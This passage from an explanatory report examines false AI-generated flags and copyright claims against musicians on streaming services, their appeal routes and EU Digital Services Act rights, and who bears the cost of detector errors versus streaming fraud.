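Objecting can also leave the uploader worse off. A claimant can answer a dispute or an appeal with a formal removal request. If YouTube accepts the request as valid, the uploader's account receives a strike, and an uploader with three strikes within 90 days can lose the channel.

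Uploaders who go through with a dispute usually win, as they did about two thirds of the time in 2025. The procedure therefore corrects many wrong claims, but only for uploaders who are willing to use it.

### How musicians appeal an AI flag

An AI flag involves no rival claimant, so the company that raised the flag usually also decides the appeal. Some distributors publish a list of the evidence they accept. Ditto Music's *My release was flagged as AI-generated. How do I prove it isn't?* lists evidence about the artist (a long history on social media, footage of live performances, and interviews or press coverage) and evidence of the work, such as project or session files. Mullings gives similar advice and suggests offering the separate recordings of each instrument.

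Evidence about the artist is easier for a reviewer to check than a session file, but it is much less relevant to whether a song was made with AI. A touring band can still use AI to generate a song, and a teenager who has never played a concert can record one without it. Asking for press coverage favours musicians who already have an audience. Session files are fairer in this respect because people who record at home usually keep them, though a singer who bought a finished backing track may have none.

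Even good evidence may not be enough to get an AI label removed. 凤凰网 reports that in September a producer called 海鲜面 complained about AI labels on QQ Music, a Chinese streaming service. The producer works with VOCALOID, software that sings the notes and words its user types in. One of the labelled songs dated from 2016, years before today's music generators. The producer supplied the separate tracks of some songs, but the service asked for more proof. VOCALOID's voice is synthetic even though a person wrote every note, so the dispute may have been partly about what the label meant.

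The singer Huang Tingting's case was more clearly about the label's wording. A service automatically labelled her new song as AI-assisted. Her studio said that people had written and sung it, and that AI had only processed the audio at a late stage. The label was narrowly accurate, so no appeal against the detector could have corrected the impression it gave listeners.

None of the musicians in these cases mentions a deadline for the company's answer. TuneCore apparently hadn't answered Michigan more than seven weeks after his album came out. Under YouTube's copyright rules, a Content ID claimant who stayed silent that long would have lost to the uploader, but when a distributor doesn't reply, the song stays off every service.

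Holding royalties until an appeal ends would help less with AI flags than with copyright claims. A service could set aside royalties for a song it had demonetised, but a song it doesn't recommend or never releases earns little or nothing to set aside.

### Rights under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU several rights that would have helped these musicians. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or demotes someone's content, or stops paying for it, must give specific reasons. It must also say whether it used automated means to find the content or reach the decision. The duty doesn't cover deceptive, high-volume commercial content, so a service might argue that it doesn't have to explain its decisions about tracks it treats as spam.

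Article 20 lets users complain to an online platform free of charge for at least six months after a decision. Qualified staff must supervise how complaints are decided, and the platform can't leave this to software alone. The Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a timely manner but sets no deadline. People whose reports of content were rejected can also complain, so a singer could appeal if a platform refused to remove an imitation of her voice.

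A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent body certified under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex disputes, and users pay little or nothing. Three months is a long time to wait when a record has a planned release date, and the platform doesn't have to follow the decision.

Appeals Centre Europe, a certified dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had received nearly 10,000 disputes since November 2024 and decided more than 1,500. It ruled against the platform in over three quarters of those decisions, including default decisions it issued because the platform hadn't supplied the content for review. The European Commission reported a lower rate across all such bodies. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases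 they closed.

Neither figure is a platform's error rate. People who take a case this far are probably more confident and determined than the average user. The disputes also came from social media, where a reviewer can compare a post with the rules. That is easier than judging a flagged song.

It's also unclear how many musicians could use these rights. Articles 20 and 21 cover online platforms that make users' content available to the public, so they may not cover a distributor such as TuneCore, which delivers recordings to other companies. The Act protects users who live or have their business in the EU, which would exclude most American and Jamaican musicians. The smallest companies are exempt from both articles.

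### What a false flag costs the musician

An independent musician may have paid for a recording long before it earns anything. One musician told the Dallas Observer that they had spent more than $5,000 on an album that then disappeared from Spotify because of activity on somebody else's playlist. The album was removed over suspected fake streams, not AI, but the loss would be the same after an AI flag. When the musician's band contacted Spotify, it got automated customer service. If a distributor refuses a recording, the musician can also miss a planned release date, lose the publicity around it, and have to spend unpaid hours assembling evidence.

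Losses on streaming services can be harder to notice when a platform stops recommending a track without deleting it. *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* (Holt, 2026) reports that Spotify removed 50 million tracks from its recommendations, though it hadn't necessarily deleted them. *TIDAL Fully Bans AI-Generated Music* (Resnikoff, 2026) reports that Tidal planned to delete about 27 million tracks. If 99.9% of those were correctly identified, the deletions would still include 27,000 human-made tracks, or 270,000 if the figure were 99%.

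Established artists can also be flagged, as Zao and Huang were, but they have other ways to respond. Zao had fans and a music press that would repeat its complaint, and Huang had a studio to issue a statement. Both could also withstand a delayed release more easily than someone whose first single never appears.

Suspicion of AI use damages a reputation even when no detector is involved. Fans accused the metalcore band Void Awaken of using AI because its record sounded polished, and a specialist music outlet contacted the band before vouching for it. The American musician Lee Neitzel asked 210 strangers for feedback on a new version of a song he first released in 2010, and about a tenth of the responses mentioned AI. An official AI label would make such doubts harder to answer, because listeners would reasonably assume the service had evidence.

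### What missed fakes cost artists, listeners and platforms

When platforms fail to detect AI-generated music, well-known artists are attractive targets. An AI-generated song appeared on the Spotify profile of the British metal band Architects, and the band didn't know until somebody pointed it out, according to Louder. *Spotify and YouTube Profiles of Legendary Jazz Musicians Hijacked by AI* (Wilkins, 2026) describes spam operators who took over the profiles of numerous jazz artists. An AI metalcore act called Broken Avenue gained more than 127,000 Spotify listeners while allegedly copying the music and artwork of real bands, according to *AI-Generated Metal Band Accused of Plagiarizing Real Artists on Spotify* (OECD, 2026).

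A better AI detector would stop only some of this. The harm to Architects came from a stranger's song appearing under the band's name, and a human impostor could have done the same. Michigan Public (2025) reports that distributors often pass songs to streaming services without checking who made them. Spotify now lets artists review releases before they appear on their profiles, according to TIME (2026). This review can catch misattributed songs without anyone judging whether they are synthetic, but artists have to do the checking themselves. It also doesn't help artists when someone imitates their voice under a different name.

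A missed fake may deceive listeners, and a false flag may keep them from hearing a human song they would have liked. Most people can't reliably recognise AI-generated music by ear, so they depend on labels they can't check. Geudens (2026) argues in *Music platforms are betting on human slop* that excluding even correctly identified AI artists from recommendations protects musicians at the expense of listeners' tastes. A visible label with a filter would give listeners more choice than silent exclusion.

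The platform or distributor pays for reviewing appeals, and may save money by not reviewing them. Suppose examining a session file takes an hour and costs $30, and the musician brings in $25 a year in fees. Reviewing one appeal would cost the distributor more than a year of that musician's fees, whether or not the flag was wrong. Missed fraud and infringement, however, bring lawsuits from companies as large as Universal. DistroKid has another reason to be cautious, because the investment firm CVC Capital is about to buy it for $2 billion.

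### The case for strict screening

False flags hurt musicians, but so does undetected fraud, because fraudulent streams take money from the pool that pays them. In the largest well-documented case, a man named Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026. He ran about 1,040 fake accounts, which at their peak played his AI-generated tracks 661,000 times a day, and he collected more than $8 million in royalties, according to LabelGrid, a distribution company. He needed a constant supply of new songs so that no single track would draw attention, and he used AI to make them. A distributor that screened for AI could have cut off that supply.

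Strict screening can raise the income of the artists who pass it, even when it wrongly removes others. Suppose that 1,000 honest artists each earn $2,000 a year from a fixed royalty pool, and that fraudulent AI tracks take 2.5% of the pool, which is close to the upper end of what Deezer's figures imply. Removing only the fraud would give each artist an extra $51 a year. If the detector also wrongly removed 10 of the artists, the remaining 990 would each gain $72 instead, because they would also divide the money that the 10 would have earned.

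The average income of the 1,000 artists rises by the same $51 in both cases. Most musicians would benefit from a strict detector even if it made many mistakes, while a few would lose everything. The gains grow with an artist's share of the pool, so the companies with the biggest catalogues gain the most. These gains are a good argument for removing fraud but a poor one for tolerating false flags, because wrongly flagged artists don't share in them.

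A service can recover much of the money without deleting every flagged song. Smith's accounts averaged about 636 plays a day each. If every track were three minutes long and played in full, that would be almost 32 hours of listening a day. Such counts are direct evidence of fraud, whether a person or an AI made the music. Fraudsters can hide this pattern by spreading their plays over more accounts and tracks, so an AI score is still useful for deciding where to look.

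### Whether the weakest pay most

The claim that errors fall hardest on those with the least bargaining power involves the risk of a false flag, the size of the loss and the chance of getting it corrected. The evidence is weakest on the risk of a false flag. Independent musicians depend on distributors such as TuneCore and Ditto, which screen releases before they reach a streaming service, so these musicians may face an extra check that a major label's artists avoid. Boisvert makes a similar point about small labels and platforms that rely on automated detectors. But no company publishes separate false positive rates for independent and major-label artists, and a service such as Deezer scans everyone's music.

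A star whose single disappears for a week could lose more money than most independent musicians earn in a year. But a musician whose only music income comes from one album can lose nearly all of it if the album is removed, and a service that doesn't recommend flagged songs makes it harder for that musician to find a first audience.

The claim has better support on correction. Zao got an answer after publicising its case, and Shokin got her video back after a reporter called. DistroKid's customers had emails go unanswered and received accusations without details. Michigan is a partial exception, since he is well known in Jamaica and got newspaper coverage, but his fame apparently didn't produce a decision. All of these people were prominent enough for someone to write about them, so the published cases probably understate how badly appeals work for musicians with no following.

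Fame raises the risk of having a voice cloned or a profile hijacked, but famous people also have more help afterwards, from managers who watch for imitations and lawyers who write to the platforms. A little-known singer such as Murphy Campbell may not discover an impostor until the impostor has claimed her songs.
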